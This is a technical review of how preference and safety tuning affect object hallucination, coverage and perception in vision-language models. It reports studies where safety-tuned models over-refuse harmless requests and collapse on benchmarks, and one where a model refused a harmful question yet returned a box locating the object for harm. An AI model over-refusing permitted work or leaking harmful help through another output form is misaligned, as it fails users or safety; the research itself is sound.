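1. LLaVA-1.5 answers questions about 4,800 images.
2. GPT-4V, an older commercial model from OpenAI, corrects the answers with as few changes as possible.
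3. SFT on the corrected answers and on reference answers makes the model more likely to produce such text itself.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer both to its original answers.

The third step is included because DPO penalises distance from the reference model, which makes it hard to learn answers that the reference model would almost never give. The DPO stage also has two extra terms. One makes a correct answer more likely with the intact image than with a copy that has 30% of its pixels masked. The other counters DPO's tendency to make preferred answers less likely.

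The table below combines AMBER results from Yang and colleagues and Feng and colleagues. All the tuned models started from LLaVA-1.5 and were tuned on feedback from other AI models. The last column roughly estimates how many objects each model invents per 100 labelled objects, based on the published averages. For example, if a model names 60 of 100 labelled objects and 25% of its mentions are invented, it has invented 60 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 20 objects.

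| Model | Coverage | Responses with an invention | Inventions per 100 labelled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7B, untuned** | 51.6% | 34.7% | 4.3 |
| HALVA | 53.0% | 32.2% | 3.7 |
| SFT stage of OPA-DPO | 52.8% | 23.2% | 3.1 |
| mDPO | 52.4% | 24.5% | 2.4 |
| HA-DPO | 52.1% | 35.6% | 4.4 |
| POVID | 51.3% | 34.3% | 4.1 |
| RLAIF-V | 50.4% | 16.2% | 1.6 |
| DAMA | 48.3% | 14.8% | 1.5 |
| OPA-DPO | 47.9% | 11.6% | 1.1 |
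| PEA-DPO | 46.7% | 10.3% | 0.9 |
| **13B, untuned** | 51.9% | 31.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT stage of OPA-DPO | 54.1% | 21.4% | 3.0 |
| HALVA | 52.6% | 30.4% | 3.6 |
| DAMA | 50.5% | 14.1% | 1.6 |
| PEA-DPO | 50.0% | 12.8% | 1.5 |
| OPA-DPO | 48.3% | 12.8% | 1.2 |
| HSA-DPO | 47.3% | 13.4% | 1.0 |

Every method that cut the share of responses containing a hallucination to below 20% also reduced coverage. The largest falls were 4.9 points for PEA-DPO on the 7B model (4.3 against the 51.0% baseline that Feng and colleagues measured themselves) and 4.6 points for HSA-DPO on the 13B model. Methods that left more hallucinations mostly kept coverage the same or raised it slightly.

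Small differences in the table mean little. Yang and colleagues report 52.1% coverage for HA-DPO, while Feng and colleagues report 49.8%. RLAIF-V's drop of 1.2 points is smaller than that 2.3-point gap. The drops of 3 to 5 points are harder to dismiss, especially because they appear with several methods.

For OPA-DPO, the drop in coverage from the untuned model also understates the effect of the preference stage. The reference model for that stage is the SFT checkpoint, which had higher coverage than the original model. DPO then lowered coverage by 4.9 points in the 7B model and 5.8 in the 13B model. It also removed an estimated two or so invented objects per 100 labelled objects in each model (last column), so the models stopped naming two to three real objects for every invented one they dropped. These are net figures, so the models may have lost more of the real objects they used to name.

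Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the training data is not the only cause. They ran DPO on the same 4,800 images without the SFT stage. The resulting 13B model had 50.4% coverage, and 27.5% of its responses contained an invented object. SFT alone did better on both measures, with 54.1% and 21.4%. In the 7B model, DPO alone led to fewer invented objects than SFT alone, but coverage was 4.8 points lower.

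### Better grades for shorter lists

Yang and colleagues also ran LLaVA-Bench to check whether the tuned models had become less helpful. The untuned models scored about 83 overall in both sizes. The table gives the change from the untuned model of the same size, in points:

| Tuned model | Overall | Conversation | Detailed description | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO, 7B | −1.6 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −1.4 |
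| POVID, 7B | +1.3 | +0.8 | +2.9 | +0.5 |
| RLAIF-V, 7B | +0.5 | −8.3 | +9.3 | +0.9 |
| OPA-DPO, 7B | +0.2 | −2.0 | +5.1 | −1.9 |
| HSA-DPO, 13B | −2.4 | −3.6 | −5.5 | −3.2 |
| OPA-DPO, 13B | +2.6 | +7.5 | +1.0 | −0.7 |

They describe the variation between most of these methods as minimal, which is fair for the overall scores but not for the conversation scores. RLAIF-V lost 8.3 points on conversation and gained 9.3 on detailed description, so its overall score barely changed. HSA-DPO's scores fell in all three categories.

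Coverage needs its own measure because a model's description score can rise even when it leaves out more objects. OPA-DPO raised the 7B model's score for detailed description by 5.1 points, while its AMBER coverage fell by 3.7. This is probably because GPT-4 gives credit for accuracy and good writing as well as for the number of objects, although the two benchmarks also use different images.

### Asking about the object directly

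In Yang and colleagues' table, accuracy on POPE fell after OPA-DPO from 84.93% to 82.60% for the 7B model and from 85.50% to 82.63% for the 13B model, though their text says it stayed the same. The test used 3,000 questions from the benchmark's adversarial set. Precision rose, from 89.10% to 95.61% for the 7B model, because the model gave fewer "yes" answers.

Those two figures are enough to work out what happened to recall, the share of present objects that the model confirms. POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so

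recall = precision × (2 × accuracy − 1) / (2 × precision − 1)

Recall fell from about 80% to 68% for both the 7B and 13B models. The 7B model's wrong "yes" answers fell from about 10% of the questions on absent objects to 3%. The loss in recall is much larger than the change in accuracy suggests, and it concerns objects that someone explicitly asked about.

Almost all of the drop in recall on direct questions occurred during SFT. The 7B model's recall was already about 68% after that stage, even though it named more objects in its descriptions than before. DPO then reduced coverage in the descriptions but left the answers to direct questions nearly unchanged, so neither test can replace the other.

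A fall in recall could mean that the model sees less or that it demands stronger evidence before it says yes. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The value of d′ falls when a model gets worse at telling present objects from absent ones, but stays the same when the model only becomes stricter. For the 7B model, d′ rose from about 2.1 to 2.3. If the normal curves are a reasonable approximation, the model became too strict but kept its ability to see these objects, and a better threshold would have given it an accuracy of about 88%. But a user who sees only the word "no" can't adjust that threshold.

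Lu and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect with APASI, which needs no human or outside AI feedback. LLaVA-1.5-7B describes an image, and its description becomes the preferred output. To make the rejected output, the model replaces about a fifth of the sentences with false ones, which it writes without seeing the image. Each false sentence is about an object that often appears with those in the description.

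| | Untuned | APASI, 23,000 images | APASI, 130,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object | 51.0% | 38.1% | 23.2% |
| POPE, F1 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| POPE, F1 when told to describe the image first | 86.9 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| AMBER yes-or-no questions, F1 | 74.7 | 86.1 | 86.7 |

The tuned models made fewer errors in descriptions but did slightly worse than the untuned model on POPE's yes-or-no questions. Lu and colleagues point out that the training didn't target that kind of answer. When they told the models to describe the image before answering, the tuned models did slightly better than the untuned one, so they probably still had access to the information. F1 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions also rose by more than 11 points, which makes a general loss of perception unlikely. But Lu and colleagues didn't report coverage, so the results don't show whether the descriptions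 became less complete.

In the same comparison, RLAIF-V scores 78.9 on POPE, 7 points below the untuned model. In the AMBER table, RLAIF-V seemed to remove many hallucinations with little loss, but doing so appears to have made the model worse at answering direct questions.

### Pairs built from the image

*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided the fall on POPE by building preference pairs around what the model can see. The researchers traced which part of an image the model attended to when it answered. The model generated the preferred answer from the image and an enlarged view of that region, and the rejected answer from the image with the region partly erased. A second set of pairs contrasted answers to clean and noisy images. The model generated all the answers itself, so the method used no human preferences.

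For LLaVA-1.5-7B, average F1 on POPE rose from 85.10 to 87.44, and the share of AMBER responses containing a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 26.7%. A separate test in the same paper found 29.27% rather than 26.7%, which indicates how much these results vary. The gains on direct questions make it unlikely that the model just said no more often. However, its descriptions could still omit more than before, and the main comparison leaves out AMBER's coverage score.

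The study is also useful for its control, because it applied ordinary DPO to the human corrections from RLHF-V. This is a rare before-and-after comparison with real human feedback, and it includes Qwen2.5-VL, a more recent model than LLaVA-1.5:

| | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, average F1 | 88.03 | 88.46 | 86.90 | 87.17 |
| AMBER, responses with an invention | 39.1% | 39.5% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
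| AMBER, F1 on whether objects exist | 93.2 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| AMBER, F1 on attributes | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| AMBER, F1 on relations | 77.9 | 78.1 | 72.6 | 72.2 |

The human feedback neither helped nor harmed these models much, possibly because the annotators had corrected another model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the untuned model favoured the rejected answer over the corrected one in 68% of the pairs, so DPO had to change its preferences substantially.

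LLaVA-1.5 also answered questions that required reading text in images, all of them ones for which its attention was already on the right place. Its accuracy was 66.29% before tuning, 65.71% after DPO on human feedback, and 70.10% after P²-DPO. The 0.58-point drop is too small to count as a loss, but the human feedback didn't improve this skill.

### When part of the image disappears

Feng and colleagues masked key content in 200 images and compared LLaVA's internal representations of the original and masked versions. The representations largely overlapped, both in the base model and in a version tuned with DPO. They call this weakness visual insensitivity. Because the base model had it too, the result shows that DPO failed to repair it, not that tuning caused it. The overlap also doesn't prove that the model would give the same answers to both versions of an image.

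The proposed remedy, PEA-DPO, adds pairs in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. For each training image, it makes 30 copies, each with a random 9% masked, and keeps the one that differs most from the original according to CLIP, a model that converts images into comparable vectors. Training then makes the correct answer more likely with the full image than with the masked one. The tested version also drops the comparison with a reference model, so its objective doesn't directly penalise moving away from the starting point.

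On Object HalBench, the 7B model's share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 53.6% to 4.3%, the largest reduction among the methods in the paper's table. The model also had the lowest coverage on AMBER. On general tests, its scores rose by 2.5 points on MMStar and 2.8 on AI2D, which tests understanding of diagrams, but fell by 1.3 and 1.9 points on the two parts of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images.

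### Is the lost detail modest or avoidable?

The researchers who report lower coverage call the drop slight. Yang and colleagues attribute it to a somewhat conservative strategy of leaving out "ambiguous details", and Feng and colleagues give nearly the same explanation. Yang and colleagues add in an appendix that the omitted details are often not central to the image.

Their own examples only partly support this. In one, the tuned model leaves out the trees around three people walking through a field, which seems minor. In another, a young man sits on concrete steps, looking at his phone. The tuned model mentions the steps, the graffiti, his sweatshirt and his backpack, but not the phone, which the SFT checkpoint did mention.

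The average loss is small if leaving out a real object matters much less than inventing one. That may be true for someone who wants a caption, since they can ask about anything missing. It is less likely to be true for a blind user who doesn't know what to ask about. By the estimates in the AMBER table, OPA-DPO's 7B model names 3.7 fewer real objects per 100 than the untuned model and invents 3.2 fewer, so its users lose slightly more than one real object for each false one they avoid.

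Feng and colleagues also argue that PEA-DPO doesn't reduce hallucinations merely by making the model write less. They report a recall of 52.30% on Object HalBench for PEA-DPO, compared with 54.50% for DAMA and 43.29% for OPA-DPO. PEA-DPO therefore loses less recall than OPA-DPO on that benchmark, but the table has no figure for the untuned model, so we can't tell whether PEA-DPO loses any.

There is better evidence that developers can avoid part of the loss. With DAMA, the 13B model lost only 1.4 points of coverage, while the share of responses with an invention fell by more than half. RLAIF-V did similarly well on descriptions, though not on POPE. Silkie, a version of the open model Qwen-VL-Chat tuned on 80,000 samples with feedback from GPT-4V, improved on both measures. Its coverage rose from 53.2% to 55.8%, and its share of responses with an invention fell slightly, from 31.0% to 29.0%.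 No method in these comparisons greatly reduced that share without losing some coverage.

Coverage also depends on the training settings. When Yang and colleagues gave the masked-image term in OPA-DPO five times its usual weight, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 11.6% to 9.3%, but coverage fell from 47.9% to 43.5%. The 7B model also got stuck repeating itself in 20.8% of its descriptions, up from 0.6%. Removing the term raised coverage to 50.7%, but the model still got stuck in 15.7% of its descriptions.

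Shorter descriptions can't account for all of RLAIF-V's improvement. EOS, a method that targets the model's decision to end its answer, gives a rough idea of what stopping sooner can achieve. In the table by Feng and colleagues, EOS lowers the 7B model's coverage to 49.1% and the share of responses containing a hallucination to 22.7%. RLAIF-V has higher coverage than EOS and a lower share of responses with hallucinations.

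A direct test would ask the tuned model about each object that only the untuned model names, along with a similar number of absent objects. This would show whether the tuned model still recognises the objects it leaves out. The test would need no new annotation because AMBER's labels are enough to list these objects.

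## Does safety tuning damage the ability to locate and describe objects?

The effect of safety tuning on how well vision-language models locate and describe objects varies widely with the training examples. One recent method left pointing accuracy almost unchanged, while an older dataset consisting mostly of refusals pushed some models' scores on questions about images far below chance. When a safety-tuned model fails to name or locate an object, it may not have recognised the object, or it may have recognised it and refused to answer.

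### The same request in two forms

Safety training usually teaches refusal in words, but many vision-language models also return points and boxes that a robot or another program can act on. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether refusals carry over to these outputs. They built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair share an image and purpose, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for a point or box. In one pair, the user wants to know which object to place on a fast conveyor belt so that it rolls off and injures someone. A model refused to answer the question, but returned a box when asked to locate the object.

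The pairs come from three benchmarks. VLSU covers direct harm, BBQ-V asks which person in a picture fits a stereotype, and Asimov-2.0 covers harm that a robot could cause. These are the average refusal rates of five models before any further tuning:

| | Asked as a question | Asked for a location |
|---|---|---|
| VLSU | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| BBQ-V | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Asimov-2.0 | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's request, didn't close the gap. One such prompt, which told Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests and let it return dummy coordinates when it did, also made the model refuse 43.7% of VLSU's harmless questions, up from none. The model's weights hadn't changed, so its underlying perceptual ability was the same as before.

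### A mixture with few refusals

Shayegani and colleagues then used SFT to make two open models refuse in both forms. They did not change the vision encoder, which turns an image into features, or the projector, which passes those features to the language model. The language model received the same visual information before and after tuning, so any loss of ability must come from how it used that information.

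For Qwen3-VL-8B, the main mixture had three parts:

1. It included 120 harmful requests with written refusals as the target answers. Of these, 100 asked for a location.
2. Another 1,400 requests were harmless but touched on similar subjects, and 400 of them asked for a location. The target was the untuned model's own answer, which the researchers kept only if it was correct.
3. The remaining 1,548 examples were ordinary grounding tasks with answers checked against labelled boxes.

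The harmless requests in the second part teach the model when not to refuse. For example, asking which of two people in a photograph is the researcher invites a stereotype. The harmless version adds that the person on the left has a PhD and leads a research project, so the model can answer from the stated facts.

The researchers also compared plain refusals, which are ordinary sentences, with placeholder refusals, which keep the usual output format. A placeholder refusal puts the explanation in a text field and returns a tiny box in the top-left corner of the image, so a program that expects coordinates still receives them.

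| | Qwen3-VL-8B, before | Plain | Placeholder | VisionReasoner-7B, before | Plain | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful location requests refused, VLSU | 9.7% | 96.5% | 98.6% | 3.9% | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| Harmful location requests refused, BBQ-V | 15.0% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 0.6% | 95.8% | 83.8% |
| Harmful location requests refused, Asimov-2.0 | 4.9% | 68.9% | 89.6% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 72.6% |
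| Harmless location requests refused, VLSU | 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Harmless questions refused, MOSSBench | 15.3% | 24.7% | 27.0% | 2.3% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| Correct pointing, PointArena | 65.5% | 65.4% | 64.9% | 62.4% | 64.1% | 63.5% |

PointArena tests ordinary pointing with 982 requests and counts an answer as correct if it falls inside the labelled outline of the target. After safety tuning with plain refusals, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 643 correct answers to 642.

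That is good evidence against a large average loss, but not against a small one. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even with paired answers, if 5% changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the standard error of the change would be about 1 point, so a true fall of 2 points would still be possible.

Some individual answers also changed between right and wrong, even though the averages were equal. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 69.2% on spatial requests and from 66.3% to 64.8% on counting requests, but rose from 46.0% to 49.5% on steerable requests, another of the benchmark's five skills. If each skill has roughly 200 requests, the model lost at least nine answers it used to get right, about six spatial and three counting, and gains elsewhere made up for almost all of them. The true number could be much higher, but the study doesn't report how many individual answers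 changed.

It doesn't test image descriptions either. A drop in coverage like the one that followed tuning against hallucination could have gone unnoticed.

### More refusals of harmless questions

The clearest drawback appeared on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests about images that look suspicious at first. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 15.3% of them before tuning and 24.7% afterwards. Shayegani and colleagues write that the increase is spread across the benchmark's three types of request, but plain refusals increased for only two: from 17% to 28% for negated harm and from 9% to 26% for counterintuitive interpretations. They stayed at 20% for exaggerated risk.

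Some of this extra caution was useful, since the model's refusal rate on a matching set of harmful requests rose from 73.8% to 85.2%. But the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests grew only from 58.5 to 60.5 points, so on this benchmark the model mostly became more likely to refuse and only slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Over-refusal benchmarks differ in what they can detect. XSTest contains only text, with questions such as how to kill a Python process, so it can't show whether an image makes a model more likely to refuse. Unlike MOSSBench, MSSBench pairs the same instruction with one image that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe, so a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on the unsafe half but fails the safe half. The controls from VLSU and BBQ-V also require locations as output, which matters because a model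 can become overcautious in one form of output but not the other.

### Removing parts of the mixture

To find out what protected pointing, Shayegani and colleagues retrained Qwen3-VL-8B from the same starting point without parts of the training mixture. All versions below use plain refusals except the one marked placeholder. The second and third columns show refusals of harmless location requests.

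| Training examples | VLSU | BBQ-V | MOSSBench refusals | Correct pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 3.7% | 1.3% | 24.7% | 65.4% |
| No harmless safety examples | 68.0% | 100.0% | 91.3% | 65.1% |
| No ordinary grounding tasks | 5.3% | 1.3% | 26.3% | 66.7% |
| No examples with real coordinates | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.3% | 6.7% |
| No examples with real coordinates, placeholder refusals | 95.7% | 99.0% | 25.0% | 52.5% |
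| No safety examples that ask for a location | 1.0% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 65.9% |
| No safety examples that ask a question | 4.3% | 2.3% | 55.0% | 68.2% |

When trained without the harmless safety examples, the model refused every harmless location request in the BBQ-V control set. It could still locate objects, since it pointed correctly on 65.1% of PointArena's requests. A developer who measured only PointArena would have missed the refusals.

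The model could still point to objects when the researchers removed the ordinary grounding tasks from the training mixture, as long as they kept the 400 harmless safety examples that asked for a location. Pointing collapsed only when they removed both. The only remaining requests for a location were then the 100 harmful ones, each with a refusal as its target answer.

Shayegani and colleagues call the fall to 6.7% a loss of capability. But the version trained on the same requests with placeholder refusals, which had to keep writing coordinates, still pointed correctly 52.5% of the time. This suggests that much of the fall came from learning to answer location requests with a sentence. It doesn't prove that the first model could still find the objects, because the two were trained separately. Even 52.5% may understate what the placeholder version could find, since PointArena would score a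 placeholder box on a harmless request as a wrong location. The study doesn't report how many wrong answers were placeholders.

The last two rows show that a model's caution in one form of output is a poor predictor of its caution in the other. When the safety examples included no location requests, the model refused more of VLSU's harmful questions than before tuning, but it refused fewer of the harmful location requests, only 1.8%. When the safety examples included no questions, the model learned to refuse harmful requests in both forms and its pointing stayed intact, but it also refused 55% of MOSSBench's harmless questions. For a model that draws boxes, safety tuning on text may therefore not affect the boxes, while safety tuning on boxes can make the model's descriptions worse.

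### When most examples are refusals

Developers commonly build a vision-language model by training a language model further on images and text, which can erase refusals it had already learned. Safety tuning for vision-language models began partly as a way to restore those refusals. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss in LLaMA-2 Chat 7B. The average success rate of text-only attacks rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, even though the researchers had filtered unsafe material out of the visual training data.

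They then applied SFT with VLGuard, a safety dataset for images and text. Attacks almost stopped working, but the model's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions rose from 19.6% to 73.2%. Its scores on three tests of image understanding changed very unevenly:

| | Before VLGuard | After VLGuard | VLGuard mixed into visual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 65.3 | 60.1 | 66.1 |
| MME | 61.2 | 2.0 | 61.2 |
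| SEED-Bench, images | 67.1 | 64.3 | 66.2 |

A model that could no longer interpret images would have done badly on all three. MME uses yes-or-no questions, so even guessing would score far above 2%. The most likely explanation is that the tuned model stopped answering "yes" or "no", although Lee and colleagues suggest that it lost earlier visual knowledge. Mixing the safety examples into the visual training prevented the collapse, but text-only attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time.

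Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, looked more closely at the cause. They describe VLGuard as 2,000 unsafe examples and 1,000 harmless ones, with short refusals as the answers to most of the unsafe ones. They compared it with text-only safety data and with a version of VLGuard in which the answers to unsafe requests explain the danger before giving a safe response. The last three columns give the change from the untuned model in percentage points:

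| | Before | Text-only safety data | VLGuard | VLGuard with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMStar | 58.5 | −1.6 | −7.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMMU | 51.0 | −1.3 | −9.4 | −6.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMT-Bench | 62.9 | −0.1 | −17.1 | −1.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MMStar | 62.9 | −2.4 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MMMU | 54.3 | −0.3 | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MMT-Bench | 60.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

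Ding and colleagues report that text-only safety data lowers scores by only 1% on average, but the average drop across the three models they tested is about 1.5 points. The claim that text-only data does less harm clearly holds for Qwen2-VL-7B, but for InternVL2.5-8B the two kinds of safety data lower scores by about the same amount.

Ding and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers from VLGuard-tuned models began with "I'm sorry". Refusals alone could explain the largest drop, Qwen2-VL-7B's fall from 62.9 to 45.8 on MMT-Bench. If the model had refused 27% of the questions at random and answered the rest as accurately as before, it would have scored about 45.9. The study gives no refusal rate for that benchmark, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

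A further experiment tested whether the content of the images triggered the refusals. The researchers took MSSBench's safe instructions and presented them with the intended image, with a blank white image and with no image at all:

| Refusals of safe instructions after VLGuard | Intended image | White image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.6% | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.5% | 48.7% | 38.0% |

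Both models refused more often with a white image, which shows nothing dangerous, than with the real photograph. The mere presence of an image seems to have become a trigger for refusal in Qwen2-VL-7B. The image made less difference for InternVL2.5-8B because that model also refused many instructions without an image. InternVL2.5-8B lost no more than about 2 points on any of the general benchmarks, so those scores were almost no help in predicting how often it would refuse harmless requests.

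### Below the level of guessing

A later test of VLGuard makes the distinction between not seeing and not answering even clearer. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, used it to tune Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before it answers. They compared the result with Think-in-Safety, which is SFT on worked safety reasoning, and with their own method, SafeGRPO:

| | Before | VLGuard | Think-in-Safety | SafeGRPO |
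|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, objects in images | 87.4% | 19.2% | 63.2% | 88.2% |
| ScienceQA | 91.9% | 5.6% | 39.5% | 93.3% |
| MM-Vet, open-ended questions | 62.9% | 30.9% | 49.0% | 64.3% |
| MOSSBench, harmless requests refused | 21.0% | 95.0% | 64.0% | 20.0% |

A model that ignored the image and always answered "yes" would score 50% on POPE's balanced questions. The tuned model's score of 19.2% therefore means that it mostly failed to give an answer the scoring program accepted. Rong and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer putting its answers in the required format and to overfitting on safety data. They kept the vision encoder and projector fixed, so the visual features were unchanged.

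This result also helps explain why the recipe of Shayegani and colleagues did much better. Both teams tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for three epochs in batches of eight, and if Rong and colleagues used all of VLGuard, each had about 3,000 examples. Shayegani and colleagues even used twice the learning rate. The most obvious difference is the training data. About two-thirds of VLGuard's examples are unsafe requests, mostly answered with refusals, while refusals made up 4% of Shayegani and colleagues' main mixture for Qwen3-VL-8B. The comparison isn't exact, because Shayegani and colleagues tuned a version of the model that doesn't write out its reasoning first, and the two teams used different AI judges to score MOSSBench.

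### Safety tuning with preferences and rewards

Training on preference pairs can penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built 93,258 training pairs from the responses of 12 models. GPT-4V, acting as an AI judge, picked the better response in each pair for both harmlessness and helpfulness. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs with DPO or PPO cut its unsafe responses on the team's own test from 44% to zero.

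SPA-VL reports that general ability "does not significantly decline". It also reports that training the projection layer together with the language model made the model slightly safer on harmful requests with images. That layer carries all the visual information into the language model, so changing it could also affect perception, but the comparison covers only safety scores.

Lee and colleagues independently tested another model, Tulu-2-VL. After DPO on SPA-VL data, its MMBench score fell from 66.3 to 65.3 and its SEED-Bench score rose from 66.1 to 66.4, but its MME score dropped from 63.2 to 50.2. Refusals on XSTest rose from 14.4% to 42.0%. The MME loss was much smaller than the one VLGuard caused, although the starting models were different. As with VLGuard, the damage was almost entirely on MME, the yes-or-no test, which suggests a change in how the model answers. Lee and colleagues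 didn't count refusals on MME, so the model may also have lost some perception.

DPO on text-only safety preferences barely affected the same model's image scores, but it also did little to improve safety with images. The average attack success rate fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%, compared with 14.0% after tuning on SPA-VL.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, separate the two goals completely. They train one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm, then tune the vision-language model to minimise

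−(helpfulness) + λ × (harm)

The weight λ rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is safe enough. If λ stayed high, the model could do well by refusing everything, because a refusal causes little harm. As λ falls towards zero, an unhelpful refusal becomes a poor choice again. The safety labels also discourage bare refusals by scoring them 0 or 1 on a scale from −3 to 3, while a response with warnings and advice can score 2 or 3.

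With fixed values of λ, results depended heavily on the value chosen, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish. Training was stable when λ could vary up to a limit. GPT-4o judged the tuned Qwen2-VL-7B more helpful than the original in 72% of comparisons on the team's own test set and safer in 69%. The main results consist entirely of such comparisons on safety-related prompts. These would reveal gibberish, but they give little evidence of whether the model still finds every object in a street scene, because a judge can prefer a fluent and considerate answer that leaves out a bicycle. The preferences also may not come mainly from people. The title refers to human feedback, but Ji and colleagues justify their labelling by citing evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators.

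SafeGRPO uses neither human nor AI preference pairs. It trains on about 3,000 image–text pairs, for which GPT-5 labelled the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe. The model must describe the image, give its own three labels and then answer or refuse. The reward is

format × (0.5 × labels + 0.5 × behaviour)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise. If the model mislabels the combination, it gets nothing for labels or behaviour. If it correctly labels a harmless request as safe on all counts, it gets 1 for answering and 0.5 for refusing. A model that refuses needlessly therefore loses half or all of the reward for labels and behaviour.

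SafeGRPO gives no reward to a badly structured response, which probably explains part of its good results, since VLGuard tuning broke the answer format. But the two methods also differ in their target behaviour, data and learning rates, so we can't conclude from this comparison that reinforcement learning itself protected perception. SafeGRPO's POPE score rose by 0.8 points on the 8B model and fell by 0.3 on the 4B model, so object recognition, as POPE measures it, probably stayed about the same.

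### Telling lost sight from unwillingness

An evaluator who counts every refusal as a wrong answer can't tell whether safety tuning damaged perception. The remedy is to sort the answers into right, wrong and declined, with a separate count for answers that the scoring program can't read. Suppose a developer asks a model to draw a box around the knife in each of 200 kitchen photographs:

| | Before safety tuning | After |
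|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 112 |
| Wrong | 40 | 28 |
| Declined | 0 | 60 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 56% after safety tuning. The tuned model was right on 112 of the 140 photographs where it answered, or 80%, so it seems to identify knives as well as before. But those 140 photographs may be easier than average, so the developer should check how the reference model did on them. If the reference model found the knife in 119, the tuned model found 7 fewer on the same photographs, and refusals can't explain that difference.

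The 60 declined photographs need a second test. The developer can ask about the same knives with neutral prompts that require an answer, such as "Draw a box around the long metal object beside the chopping board". The developer can also mark four regions and ask which one contains the knife, in which case guessing would score 25%. If the model writes coordinates, the developer can supply the first characters of the answer so that the model has to continue with numbers.

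The reference model has to take the same second test, because the new wording may be easier or harder than the old. If it finds 41 of the 60 knives and the tuned model finds 40, almost none of the refusals were due to a lost ability to locate knives. If the tuned model finds only 20, it may have lost some of that ability, though forcing an answer could also have disrupted its performance. The test should also include photographs without a knife, to catch a model that draws a box whether or not a knife is present.

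Automatic scoring of refusals can also confuse the two causes. SafeGRPO's training reward identifies refusals by words such as "sorry" and "cannot". That rule counts "I cannot see a bicycle in this picture" as a refusal, even if the picture contains no bicycle. MOSSBench's scoring instructions treat "unfortunately" as a sign of refusal and count any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate. A low refusal rate on MOSSBench therefore doesn't show that the model described anything correctly.

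The confusion can also make a damaged model look safer. On harmful requests to locate something, the judge that Shayegani and colleagues used counts both an empty answer and a box around something clearly irrelevant as refusals, so a model that had lost all ability to locate objects would get a perfect safety score. The version that pointed correctly on only 6.7% of PointArena's requests "refused" 100% of VLSU's harmful requests.

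A model's internal responses can help explain why it refuses a request. Shayegani and colleagues scored the model's internal response to each request on a scale where ordinary text prompts sit at 0 and harmful ones at 1. Safety tuning with plain refusals moved harmful location requests from an average of 0.23 to 0.56 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and harmless ones from 0.15 to 0.25. This is consistent with the model having learned to treat mainly the harmful requests as harmful. But the scale measures how much a request resembles a harmful one, so it can't show whether the model still recognises the object.

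Placeholder refusals also need care in deployed systems. A person can read the sentence that declines the request, but a program that reads only the coordinates will receive a valid box in the corner of the image. A robot could then reach for whatever is there, unless its developers have designed it to treat that box as a refusal.

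## Why does tuning cause forgetting, and why does reinforcement learning often cause less?

Tuning can make a model lose a correct detection in two ways. The training signal can favour a wrong answer on that image, or training on other images can change the answer as a side effect. The formula behind RLHF and DPO describes only the first way.

### When the reward favours the wrong answer

The model that maximises the KL-penalised objective satisfies

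new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a night scene shows a cyclist at the kerb. A model gives a probability of 0.8 to the correct answer, that a cyclist is there, and 0.2 to the wrong answer, that the kerb is empty. The reward model mistakenly scores the wrong answer one point higher than the correct one.

With β = 1, the wrong answer's weight grows from 0.2 to 0.2 × e, or about 0.54, while the correct answer's weight stays at 0.8. After rescaling, the correct answer has a probability of 0.60, so a model that reports its most likely answer still reports the cyclist. With β = 0.5, the wrong answer's weight grows to 0.2 × e², or about 1.48. The correct answer's probability falls to 0.35, and the model stops reporting the cyclist. The model switches to the wrong answer when β drops below about 0.72.

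If the correct answer had started at a probability of 0.99, it would still have 0.93 at β = 0.5. An error in the reward model is therefore most likely to flip detections that the perception model only just got right.

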